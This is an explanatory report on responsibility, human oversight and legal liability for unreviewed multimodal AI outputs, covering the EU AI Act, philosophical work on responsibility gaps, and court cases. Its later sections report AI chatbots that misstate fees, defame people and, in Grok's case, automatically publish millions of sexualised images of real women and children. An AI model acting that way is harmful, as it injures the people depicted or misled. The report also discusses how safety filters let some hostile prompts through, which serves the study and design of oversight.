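# Accountability and human control for multimodal AI outputs that no one fully reviews

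## Multimodal outputs and the degrees of human oversight

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of content, such as text, images, speech and video. Examples include a chat assistant that answers a question about a photograph and a program that turns a written request into a video with sound. Businesses, hospitals and individuals use such systems to make advertisements, draft reports on medical scans and edit family pictures. Much of the output reaches its audience before anyone has examined it closely, and some of it is never examined.

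The most obvious reason that no one fully reviews these outputs is their volume. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. The Next Web, a technology news site, notes that this is the company's own figure and that no outsider has audited it. If it is roughly right, looking at each image for five seconds would take about 104,000 people working forty hours a week.

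Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, check, override or stop a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computing, psychology, law and philosophy, attaches two conditions to the term. Oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign and train someone to do it. Its effectiveness depends on whether harms become less likely and less severe, which a reviewer's name on a form does not establish.

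### One image, from prompt to publication

Suppose a travel agency employee wants an advertisement. He uploads a holiday photograph of a woman, which a customer had sent in, and asks an image generator to put her on the terrace of a new hotel at sunset, with a drink in her hand.

A person is certainly present at this first stage, the prompt and the upload, and may be the only one in the whole process who can find out whether the customer agreed to appear in an advertisement. The question of consent matters more as the tools improve. OpenAI promotes its September 2026 model as better at keeping the subjects of reference photos recognisable in new settings.

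Software then usually rewrites the prompt. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* explains that a general language model automatically revises the user's text to improve results and returns the new wording in a separate data field. Google's similar tool for its Imagen models is on by default for several versions. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers get the rewritten prompt back only if the original had fewer than thirty words, so an employee who writes a forty-word prompt cannot read the text used to generate the picture. A person can intervene at this stage only if the application displays the new wording and waits for approval.

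Some systems next retrieve outside material. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document that the company published with an earlier model, describes a "thinking mode" that searches the web live while making images and can produce several images from one prompt. For the advertisement, the software might look up the hotel's terrace or its opening date. Nobody at the agency chose those web pages, and the employee may not know that they shaped the result. The software then generates the output with no person involved.

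OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety filter made up of several checks. A language model first screens the request and refuses it if it breaks company policy. A second model, which can interpret both images and text, then checks the uploaded photo and the prompt, separately and together, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. The card mentions human reviewers only in connection with biological risks, where they work alongside automated systems to find patterns of misuse across conversations.

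OpenAI tested this chain on prompts its staff designed to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, the more precise of two new models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The faster model, Flare, let through 1.41%, and the previous generation let through 1.64%, but the differences among the three are not statistically significant. Sunburst's leakage rate varied by subject, from zero for extremism prompts to 2.86% for prompts about wrongdoing. Because the prompts were deliberately hostile, these rates do not measure how many of the 3 billion weekly images are harmful, and OpenAI adds that the automated grading may contain errors. The test also covers only breaches of company policy, not whether the hotel has a terrace or whether the customer said yes.

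At the last stage, publication, the employee can look at the picture, discard it, ask for another or post it. He can also connect the generator to scheduling software that posts without him. Ordinarily, people act at the start and end of the process, and software does everything in between.

### Four degrees of oversight

The strictest degree of oversight is human review of every output before release. For example, a radiologist might read and correct each AI-drafted report before it goes into the patient's file. Gaube and colleagues use the radiologist's correction as their example of "real-time oversight", in which someone can halt or change a single output before it does harm.

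A lighter arrangement is for people to review only the outputs that software or a colleague has flagged. For example, a hospital could have a radiologist review only the head scans that a tool scores above some threshold for the probability of a bleed. This reduces the workload, but the radiologist never sees the bleeds that the tool scored too low. OpenAI's test gives a sense of how much this kind of review can miss. Someone who looked only at the blocked requests would have seen the 21.9% and none of the 1.09%, missing about one in twenty-one of the requests that did not end in a harmless image.

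With monitoring after release, outputs go out at once and people study them later, often in bulk. A developer may watch for a decline in accuracy over several weeks and retrain the system, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. OpenAI's enforcement on biological risk also works this way in some cases, with the company suspending accounts after it detects continuing misuse. Some faults become visible only when many outputs are studied together. For example, reviewers could discover that a tool misses more bleeds in women than in men from a thousand reports, but not from one. Bad outputs can harm the people who receive them before the fault is found.

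At the lowest degree, no one reviews the outputs at all. The travel agency might link its image generator to a mailing list, so that every subscriber gets a personalised picture that no employee has opened. The provider's safety filter would still run, but a filter alone is not human oversight under Gaube and colleagues' definition, which allows technology to support the activity but requires people to do the monitoring and intervening.

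These degrees describe who reviews an output and when, but not how well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. It is a position paper that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its subject is AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but two of its observations also apply to the travel agency. The person who uses the tool to get a job done is also the person who is supposed to check it, and people who must approve one item after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. The agency nominally reviews everything, since the employee sees each picture before he posts it, but if he has forty advertisements to finish by the evening, the real degree of oversight is probably closer to none.

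### Why images, speech and video are harder to oversee than text

Text is comparatively quick to check because a reader can skim it, search it or compare two drafts line by line. Checking a speech or video clip properly takes at least its running time, and usually longer, because the reviewer has to follow picture, sound and captions at once and go back when something seems wrong. In an eight-hour day without a break, one person could watch 480 one-minute clips, once each. Transcripts help with the words but lose the tone, the identity of the voice and everything on the screen. Still images are faster to look over, but a reviewer can easily miss a sign in the background or a line of small print. Current generators can also render dense text inside a picture, where an ordinary word search does not find it.

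Images of real people add a problem that more review time does not solve. In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, meaning fabricated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely pass as authentic. A reviewer can see that a picture shows a recognisable woman but cannot tell from the image whether she consented. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban can therefore apply to the generation of one image and not to that of an identical one. For systems intended to make such images, the regulation's preamble accordingly calls for means to collect and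 demonstrate consent.

One response is to restrict inputs, which reduces the need to judge outputs. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person when it launched the video generator. These restrictions are easy to enforce, but they also stop people who want to animate a picture of themselves.

An image and a caption that are harmless separately can be harmful together. If a portrait of a schoolteacher appears above the sentence "Police have released a picture of the suspect," the combination accuses an identifiable person of a crime. A reviewer who checked only the text and another who checked only the image would each approve their half. For this reason, OpenAI's safeguards include a joint analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, aimed at malicious edits that neither reveals alone. However, this analysis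 happens inside the generator, and people often write the caption at publication, after the last automated check has run. Only someone who sees the image and caption together, where the audience will see them, can judge the combination.

### Who answers for the image

The travel agency publishes its advertisement. The customer has never stayed at the hotel, does not drink, and learns about the picture from her employer. The case raises questions of accountability, responsibility and liability, which ordinary speech tends to run together. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, calls the three concepts "closely related yet different" in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on its AI principles, and notes that their meanings vary between cultures and languages.

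A person or organisation is responsible when a task, or the blame for an outcome, properly belongs to them. If the agency had told the employee to obtain consent for every recognisable face, the task was his and he bears much of the blame. If his manager set a quota that left no time to ask, the manager bears some of that blame instead.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. Even if the agency's director never saw the picture, she must be able to tell the customer or a data protection authority who made it, from which photograph, and what checks the agency had in place. The unseen rewritten prompt makes this harder, because nobody can fully explain an output without knowing the instruction that produced it.

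Liability is a legal duty to pay, stop or repair after harm or a breach. A court might order the agency to withdraw the advertisement and compensate the customer.

The three can fall on different parties. In many legal systems an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit at work, so the agency can be liable even if one man is mostly to blame. Someone can also be made responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so, while everyone else gets an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious failure of badly designed oversight. An employee is in that position if the agency names him "reviewer" of an automatic mailing that he cannot stop.

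The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the roles of provider and deployer recur throughout the law on multimodal outputs. A legal briefing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, paraphrases both definitions. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether free or for money. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, OpenAI or Google would be the provider and the travel agency the deployer. The same employee making a birthday card at home is neither. An agency that commissioned its own image tool and offered it to other agencies under its own brand would become a provider. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market.

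### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, carry the heaviest duties. Systems that converse with people or generate content carry transparency duties, and the remainder carry almost none. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The parts of the Act start on different dates, several of which were changed by the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act the same day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).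 Providers whose generators were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, and new bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material start on that date. High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III were moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. High-risk systems already in use before the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) adds a last date, 31 December 2030, for AI components of certain large-scale EU databases. The Act's requirement of human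 oversight is one of the high-risk duties, so it is also delayed until 2027 and 2028. An image generator that a travel agency uses for advertising will ordinarily not be high-risk, so the Act may require the agency to label the picture of its customer, but it does not require anyone there to look at it first.

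## Assigning responsibility before a system is released

Suppose the travel agency does link its image generator to the mailing list, and one subscriber books a holiday because her personalised picture shows a hotel with a swimming pool. The hotel has no pool. No employee ever opened the picture, and the agency is tempted to tell her that nobody was at fault. An argument supports that reply:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
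2. Nobody controlled this output or could foresee it.
3. So nobody is responsible for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to show that a premise is false. If the argument is sound, an organisation that names someone as responsible for unreviewed outputs is only choosing a scapegoat.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the argument its best-known form. Matthias argues that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the facts surrounding her action, decides freely and has alternatives. For ordinary machines, we can usually use these conditions to decide whom to blame. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns normally and its user burns down his house, he is at fault, but the maker is at fault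 if the candle explodes.

Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift system in an office tower that adjusts its own settings to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Programmers once wrote every instruction and could find every error, but with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, they can only test it and infer what it has learned. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

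He also considered the obvious remedy of having a person check each result. Another of his cases is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm every diagnosis would defeat its purpose, because those places have no expert. The travel agency could make a similar argument, because if it had enough staff to open every personalised picture, it would have less reason to automate the mailing.

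The lift, however, learns by trial and error while people are riding in it, whereas an image generator typically keeps the same learned settings until its developer updates it. The generator's individual outputs are hard to predict because requests vary and generation has a random element, but the developer can test the fixed version before anyone uses it. However, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that providers update their models after release and deployers change the documents that the models search. The system may therefore have changed within a week of being tested.

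Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to an outcome, a difficulty known as the "problem of many hands." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the difficulty grows with the complexity of the technology. One company trained the agency's image generator, perhaps on photographs licensed from another. A marketing manager wrote the prompt template, and a contractor connected the generator to the mailing list, so all of them can truthfully say that others contributed too.

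The problem of many hands and the problem of learning machines call for different remedies. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine. When many hands are involved, control is divided among them, and the organisations can agree in advance who answers for each part.

### Testing the premises

Although nobody at the agency controlled the picture of the pool, its director could decide whether pictures went out unseen. Moral philosophers reason in the same way about a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without proper warnings. He regards that as a different point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to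 choose. The lack of a safer choice is more plausible for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower than for hotel advertisements, because the agency could have sent every subscriber the same picture after one employee had checked it.

Matthias denies that statistics can supply the foresight needed for responsibility. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he says, that does not guarantee against a particular error, so it does not help settle who is responsible. But we rarely demand a guarantee before holding people responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot predict the result, but others may hold her to account for it because she knew what sort of method she was using. Likewise, if the agency's tests show that one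 picture in two hundred contains an invented pool, and it sends ten thousand, it should expect about fifty false pictures. It can decide whether to send the pictures without knowing which subscribers will receive the false ones.

This reply covers only the kinds of fault that someone has found or had reason to look for. If a generator makes an error that no reasonable test would have checked for, the second premise may be true the first time it happens, but after the first complaint the agency knows about that kind of error too.

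The first premise is also open to challenge, because some responsibility comes with a role. A newspaper editor answers for an article she did not read. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that whether we can hold someone responsible depends partly on their position in a recognised system of duties. They describe an airline pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. In the last seconds before a crash he may be unable to do anything useful, but he had an earlier duty to check, or have others check, that the system would let him do what he ought to do. Responsibility for the crash traces back to him if he neglected that duty, and to an engineer if he checked properly but could not have discovered the engineer's mistake.

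The designers have a matching duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult. This is a reason for providers of image generators to show customers the rewritten prompt.

Part of the argument still holds despite these replies. There can be harmful outputs for which nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved took sensible precautions and the fault was new. But Matthias says at the start that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, and his conclusion is much weaker once we separate them. Someone can have a duty to explain an output, correct it or pay for the damage without deserving blame for it. Matthias himself mentions taxes and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are no one's fault.

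### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep such control, but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they intended to apply outside the military as well.

They call one condition tracking. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour changes when the relevant reasons or facts change. Their clearest example of failure is a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified the pictures correctly, but most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program had learned to recognise snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Correct answers therefore do not establish tracking. The practical way to check for it is to change the facts in a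 test and see what the system does.

The reasons can come from people other than the system's operator. An automated car should follow the traffic laws that public authorities have made, even if the driver interprets them differently. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and it does what she wanted, the attack is under meaningful human control and she is culpable. An agency that orders pictures of imaginary pools to deceive its customers is also in control and culpable, so there is no responsibility gap.

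Organisations can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The travel agency could limit its generator to changing the lighting in a hotel's own photographs.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

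A gap in responsibility can open even when everyone means well. In the military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for using it. The same could happen with the hotel pictures. The developer's engineers know that the generator invents details but think the agency is responsible for the accuracy of its advertisements. The marketing manager accepts responsibility for the advertisements but believes that the tool only retouches photographs. Naming her as responsible in a policy document would not help, but having her spend half an hour looking at the tool's mistakes might.

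An organisation can use these conditions to decide what to look for before release, but they do not set a threshold for passing. How much responsiveness is enough, and whose reasons count, depend on the setting. The authors accept that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible person can also lead to unfair blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

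One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

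Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission on the accident found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that an account focused on them leaves out the displays' designers, the plant's managers and its regulators.

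Her study interprets accidents that others had already investigated, so it does not show how often the wrong person is blamed. It does identify who might be wrongly blamed. For an unreviewed advertisement or video, that is probably the employee who pressed "publish" or whose name is on the review rota. A sensible safeguard is to hold people responsible for a stage of production only if they can change or stop it and can get the information they need to judge it. If no such person exists, the organisation has to give someone that power and information, or postpone the release. Whether reviewers have enough time is a separate question about their working conditions.

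### Drawing up the allocation

An organisation can turn these ideas into a table with one row for each stage of production and four questions about each row.

A good starting point for the table's rows is the division that Chaturvedi and colleagues use, in which providers supply the model, integrators build tools and interfaces around it, deployers put it into use, and overseers monitor it. Most products need more rows, because one company may do several of these jobs and a video may combine a script, a voice and a face from different suppliers. The connections between components need rows too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital that uses four linked programs from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of a ward alarm after surgery. When the first vendor improves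 its estimates, the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. If the table had a row for each program but none for the links between them, no one would be responsible for the alarm's lower reliability.

The organisation then asks of each stage:

- **Who can change it?** The answer should be someone who could alter or stop this part tomorrow. Sometimes the only available power is to stop buying it.
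- **Who knows its faults?** This is often someone else, such as the supplier's engineers or the staff who take complaints. If so, the organisation has to arrange for them to tell the person with the power to act.
- **Who profits from it?** Profit does not prove fault, but it shows who has a motive to overlook a problem and who has the money to fix it. If the party that earns most from a stage answers for nothing, someone weaker may be carrying its risk.
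- **Who answers for it?** The last column holds one post or body. If two managers share a row, each can assume that the other has dealt with the problem.

The person in the last column must explain what happened and make sure someone corrects it, even though others may deserve some or all of the blame. Outside suppliers can answer for their own components only under a contract, so someone inside the organisation must answer for the choice of supplier and the contract terms. The organisation should assign these responsibilities before release, because at that point it can still refuse a component or insist on a contract term, and no customers depend on the product yet.

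The evidence that such tables work is thin. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for software teams. An analyst compares what the system does with what each person involved is supposed to do, looks for responsibilities that are incomplete, ambiguous, conflicting or untraceable, and writes an oversight requirement for each. In a user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores than documents from an established method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project. The study suggests that such tables make documents clearer, but it does not show that they prevent harm. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their framework as an unvalidated synthesis. However, they report that deployments routinely lack any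 named accountable actor, which a short table would at least fix.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The law settles some of the answers. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a business that thinks of itself as a mere user of someone else's system can acquire all the duties of a provider. The European Commission's help site publishes the current text, as amended in July 2026, as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The rule applies in three situations, all of which concern high-risk systems:

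- A business puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chat assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it has to help its successor. Since the July amendments, that help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. A provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to give this help. A business that ignores such a term could take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them,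 so it should read the supplier's terms before it starts building.

In Schnurr's example of a change of purpose, a company gives a general chat system a job description and a batch of CVs and receives a ranked list of applicants. The company becomes a provider because recruitment is a high-risk use, even though it has not altered the technology. A retailer has probably made a substantial modification if it buys a tool for screening job applicants and then uses it to decide promotions, adds staff attendance data and has it analyse candidates' videos.

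Other cases are unclear, such as a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which people in the personnel department use to summarise CVs while still ranking the candidates themselves. Schnurr doubts that this should make the company a provider, because a low threshold would cover many ordinary users. He wrote for a think tank whose series on the Act had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. His doubt is still reasonable, because general-purpose systems have no initial assessment that fixes their purpose, so there is no baseline for measuring a change.

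The new provider's duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is 2 December 2027 for recruitment. A contract signed now may still be running then, so the parties have good reason to decide at signing who will hold the documents.

### Open-weight models and AI agents

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. This gives users much of the control, because the developer cannot repair or withdraw a copy running on someone else's computer, and the person running it can retrain it or remove its safeguards. The developer probably still knows most about the original model's faults. In an allocation table, the developer can therefore answer for the model and documentation it published, and whoever runs the copy should answer for the version in use and any changes to it.

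The AI Act has no blanket exemption for open models. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's non-binding July guidelines on transparency, reports that providers of open-source AI systems have the same transparency duties as other providers, while those who supply only components are not directly subject to them. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work for a business that has downloaded a model under a standard licence, since it may never have dealt with the developer.

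According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), not every modification of a general-purpose model makes the modifier the provider of a new model. But when a change is too small to create a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines on such models settle who must ensure that the modified version complies, so perhaps nobody will update the documentation. A business that retrains a downloaded model on its own data should therefore record what it changed, even if the law does not clearly require it.

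According to DLA Piper, the July guidelines require an AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract with a person to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The Act itself has no legal category of agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated things, the model and the system around it, which may have different providers. They advise providers to start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

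Schnurr observes that Article 25 suits agents badly because it assumes that somebody decides to change a system's purpose. An office agent asked to deal with a manager's inbox might start comparing job applicants, although no one chose to use it for recruitment. An allocation table can handle this better if it has a row for each permission. Whoever grants a permission, such as reading applications or making payments, is responsible for what the agent does with it. The provider is responsible for whether the agent stays within its permissions.

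### A wrong fee from a talking avatar

In an invented example, an investment firm puts an avatar on its website, a realistic talking figure that answers customers' questions. The firm's digital team built it with a language model from one company and a synthetic voice from another. A customer who wants to move twelve shareholdings to a different firm asks what the transfer will cost. The listed price is €50 per holding, but the avatar says "fifteen euros". She expects to pay €180, but the firm deducts €600.

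The firm had the avatar built and runs it under its own name, so it is both the avatar's provider and its deployer. It is the provider under the ordinary definition, and Article 25 does not apply because quoting a transfer fee is not a high-risk use. As provider, the firm must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, even though the avatar uses other companies' components. If the firm had instead rented a finished avatar sold under a vendor's name, the vendor would be the provider. But if the firm then used that avatar to assess customers' creditworthiness, a high-risk use, Article 25 would ordinarily make the firm the provider.

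Before release, the firm could have completed its allocation like this:

| Stage | Who can change it | Who knows its faults | Who profits | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | Pricing department | Pricing department | The firm, through fees | Head of pricing |
| Language model | Model company; the firm can only pick another version or supplier | Model company in general; the firm for questions about its own fees | Model company, through usage charges | Model company, to the firm under contract |
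| Synthetic voice | Voice company | Voice company; anyone who tests it by listening | Voice company, through usage charges | Voice company, to the firm under contract |
| Assembly: instructions, link to the price list, captions | Digital team | Digital team | The firm, through lower staff costs | Head of digital services |
| Choice of suppliers and decision to release | Retail director | Retail director, if the teams pass on their test results | The firm; the director too, if a bonus depends on the launch | Retail director |
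| Live conversations | Customer-service manager, who can switch the avatar off | Service staff, through complaints | The firm, through lower staff costs | Customer-service manager |

The retail director also answers to the customer for the whole service. The customer should not have to work out which supplier made the mistake before anyone will talk to her. The table lists the service employee who takes her call only as someone who learns of faults. He cannot change the avatar and did not hear the conversation, so the firm has no good reason to blame him for the mistake.

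Several faults could have produced the wrong figure. The price list might have been out of date, the model might have generated a price that was not on it, or the voice might have misread a correct text, since "fifty" and "fifteen" sound alike. The firm can tell these faults apart only if it logged both the written answer and the recording. If the written answer was €50 but the recording has "fifteen", the fault lies in the voice or in how the digital team connected it.

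Who deserves blame depends on what people knew. If the voice company had warned its customers about numbers and the head of digital services ignored the warning, much of the blame is his. If the company knew and kept quiet, it deserves most of the blame. If the director released the avatar after her team had asked for another week of testing, she shares the blame. Even if nobody had met the fault before and reasonable tests would have missed it, the director has to explain the error to the customer, and the head of digital services has to make sure it does not happen again. Whether the firm must also refund the €420 difference is a matter of legal liability.

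A short test before release could have exposed several of these faults. The digital team could have changed the transfer fee to €70 in a copy of the price list, asked the avatar the same question aloud and listened to the answer. If it still said fifty, it was not using the list. A caption showing €70 while the voice said seventeen would have revealed a fault in the voice. As a further safeguard, the firm could have the avatar display every fee on screen, copied directly from the price list, and ask the customer to confirm the amount before any transfer begins.

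## Legal liability when an output causes harm

The investment firm's customer could probably recover her €420 in court. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided a similar dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

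Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. These requirements apply to speech as much as to text, so the firm would be liable for the avatar's "fifteen euros" in the same way. A spoken statement is harder to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a customer who heard a voice may depend on a recording that only the firm holds.

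When the output is a picture, a judge must first decide what it asserts. An advertisement that shows a swimming pool at a named hotel implies that the hotel has one, but nobody would treat the orange sky above the pool as a promise of good weather. The tribunal's decision also has limited authority, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. An American appeals court has since been similarly unwilling to treat software as the one who acts. Techdirt, a blog on technology and law, reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit interpreted the federal hacking statute to mean that a person, not the AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Even under that interpretation, it can be hard to determine which person accessed the computer.

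Someone who has never dealt with the company may also be able to sue for defamation if an output makes a false claim about her. The rules differ by country, but she generally has to show that the statement identified her, reached someone else and damaged her reputation. In the United States she must also prove that it was false and that the publisher was at least careless. Mark Walters, an American radio host, failed to meet these requirements in 2025 after ChatGPT had described him to a journalist as an embezzler. The Georgia court ruled against him partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. A court in Hamburg was stricter that year with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated on the social network X that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The court issued an interim order that forbade xAI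 to repeat the claim and treated the company as responsible for the chatbot's post.

A fake photograph can defame its subject if viewers believe it. But when a chatbot posts a picture that undresses a woman directly below the public request for it, most viewers know the picture is false, and she still suffers. Victims of such pictures have therefore turned to areas of law other than defamation, and many of their cases concern Grok.

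### How Grok published the pictures

From late December 2025, users flooded Grok's account on X with requests to alter real photographs of women and children, and the account posted the results publicly, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Interest jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

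An ordinary image generator returns the picture to the person who requested it, who then decides whether to publish it. On X, Grok published pictures automatically, before even the person who requested them had seen them. xAI also owned X, so one business was responsible for both the generator and the network. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, so the same business appears in the lawsuits under several names.

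Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, describes several points at which a company shapes what its generator produces. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company adds to every request. Grok's published system prompt included a statement that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Another is the handling of finished images. xAI's software could recognise explicit images and hid them behind a warning that users had to click, but the company could have used the same software to block them. Salvaggio also mentions hidden prompt rewriting, which he describes as common in the industry, but he gives no example of how Grok changed a request.

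### How many pictures there were

The best-known estimate is that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The CCDH estimated that Grok had produced 4.6 million images in total and scaled up the sample counts to about 3,003,000 sexualised images, including 23,300 that probably showed children.

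Sampling error has little effect on the larger figure, because a random sample of 20,000 gives the share to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so the true figure could reasonably be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly.

Conger and colleagues report that the count of 3 million sexualised Grok images included any that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of an imaginary person in swimwear could therefore add to the total. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group behind the count cautioned that it had not analysed the original photographs or the prompts and had not determined consent. Nobody knows how many of the images showed real people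 who had not agreed, but campaigners have described all of them as "non-consensual".

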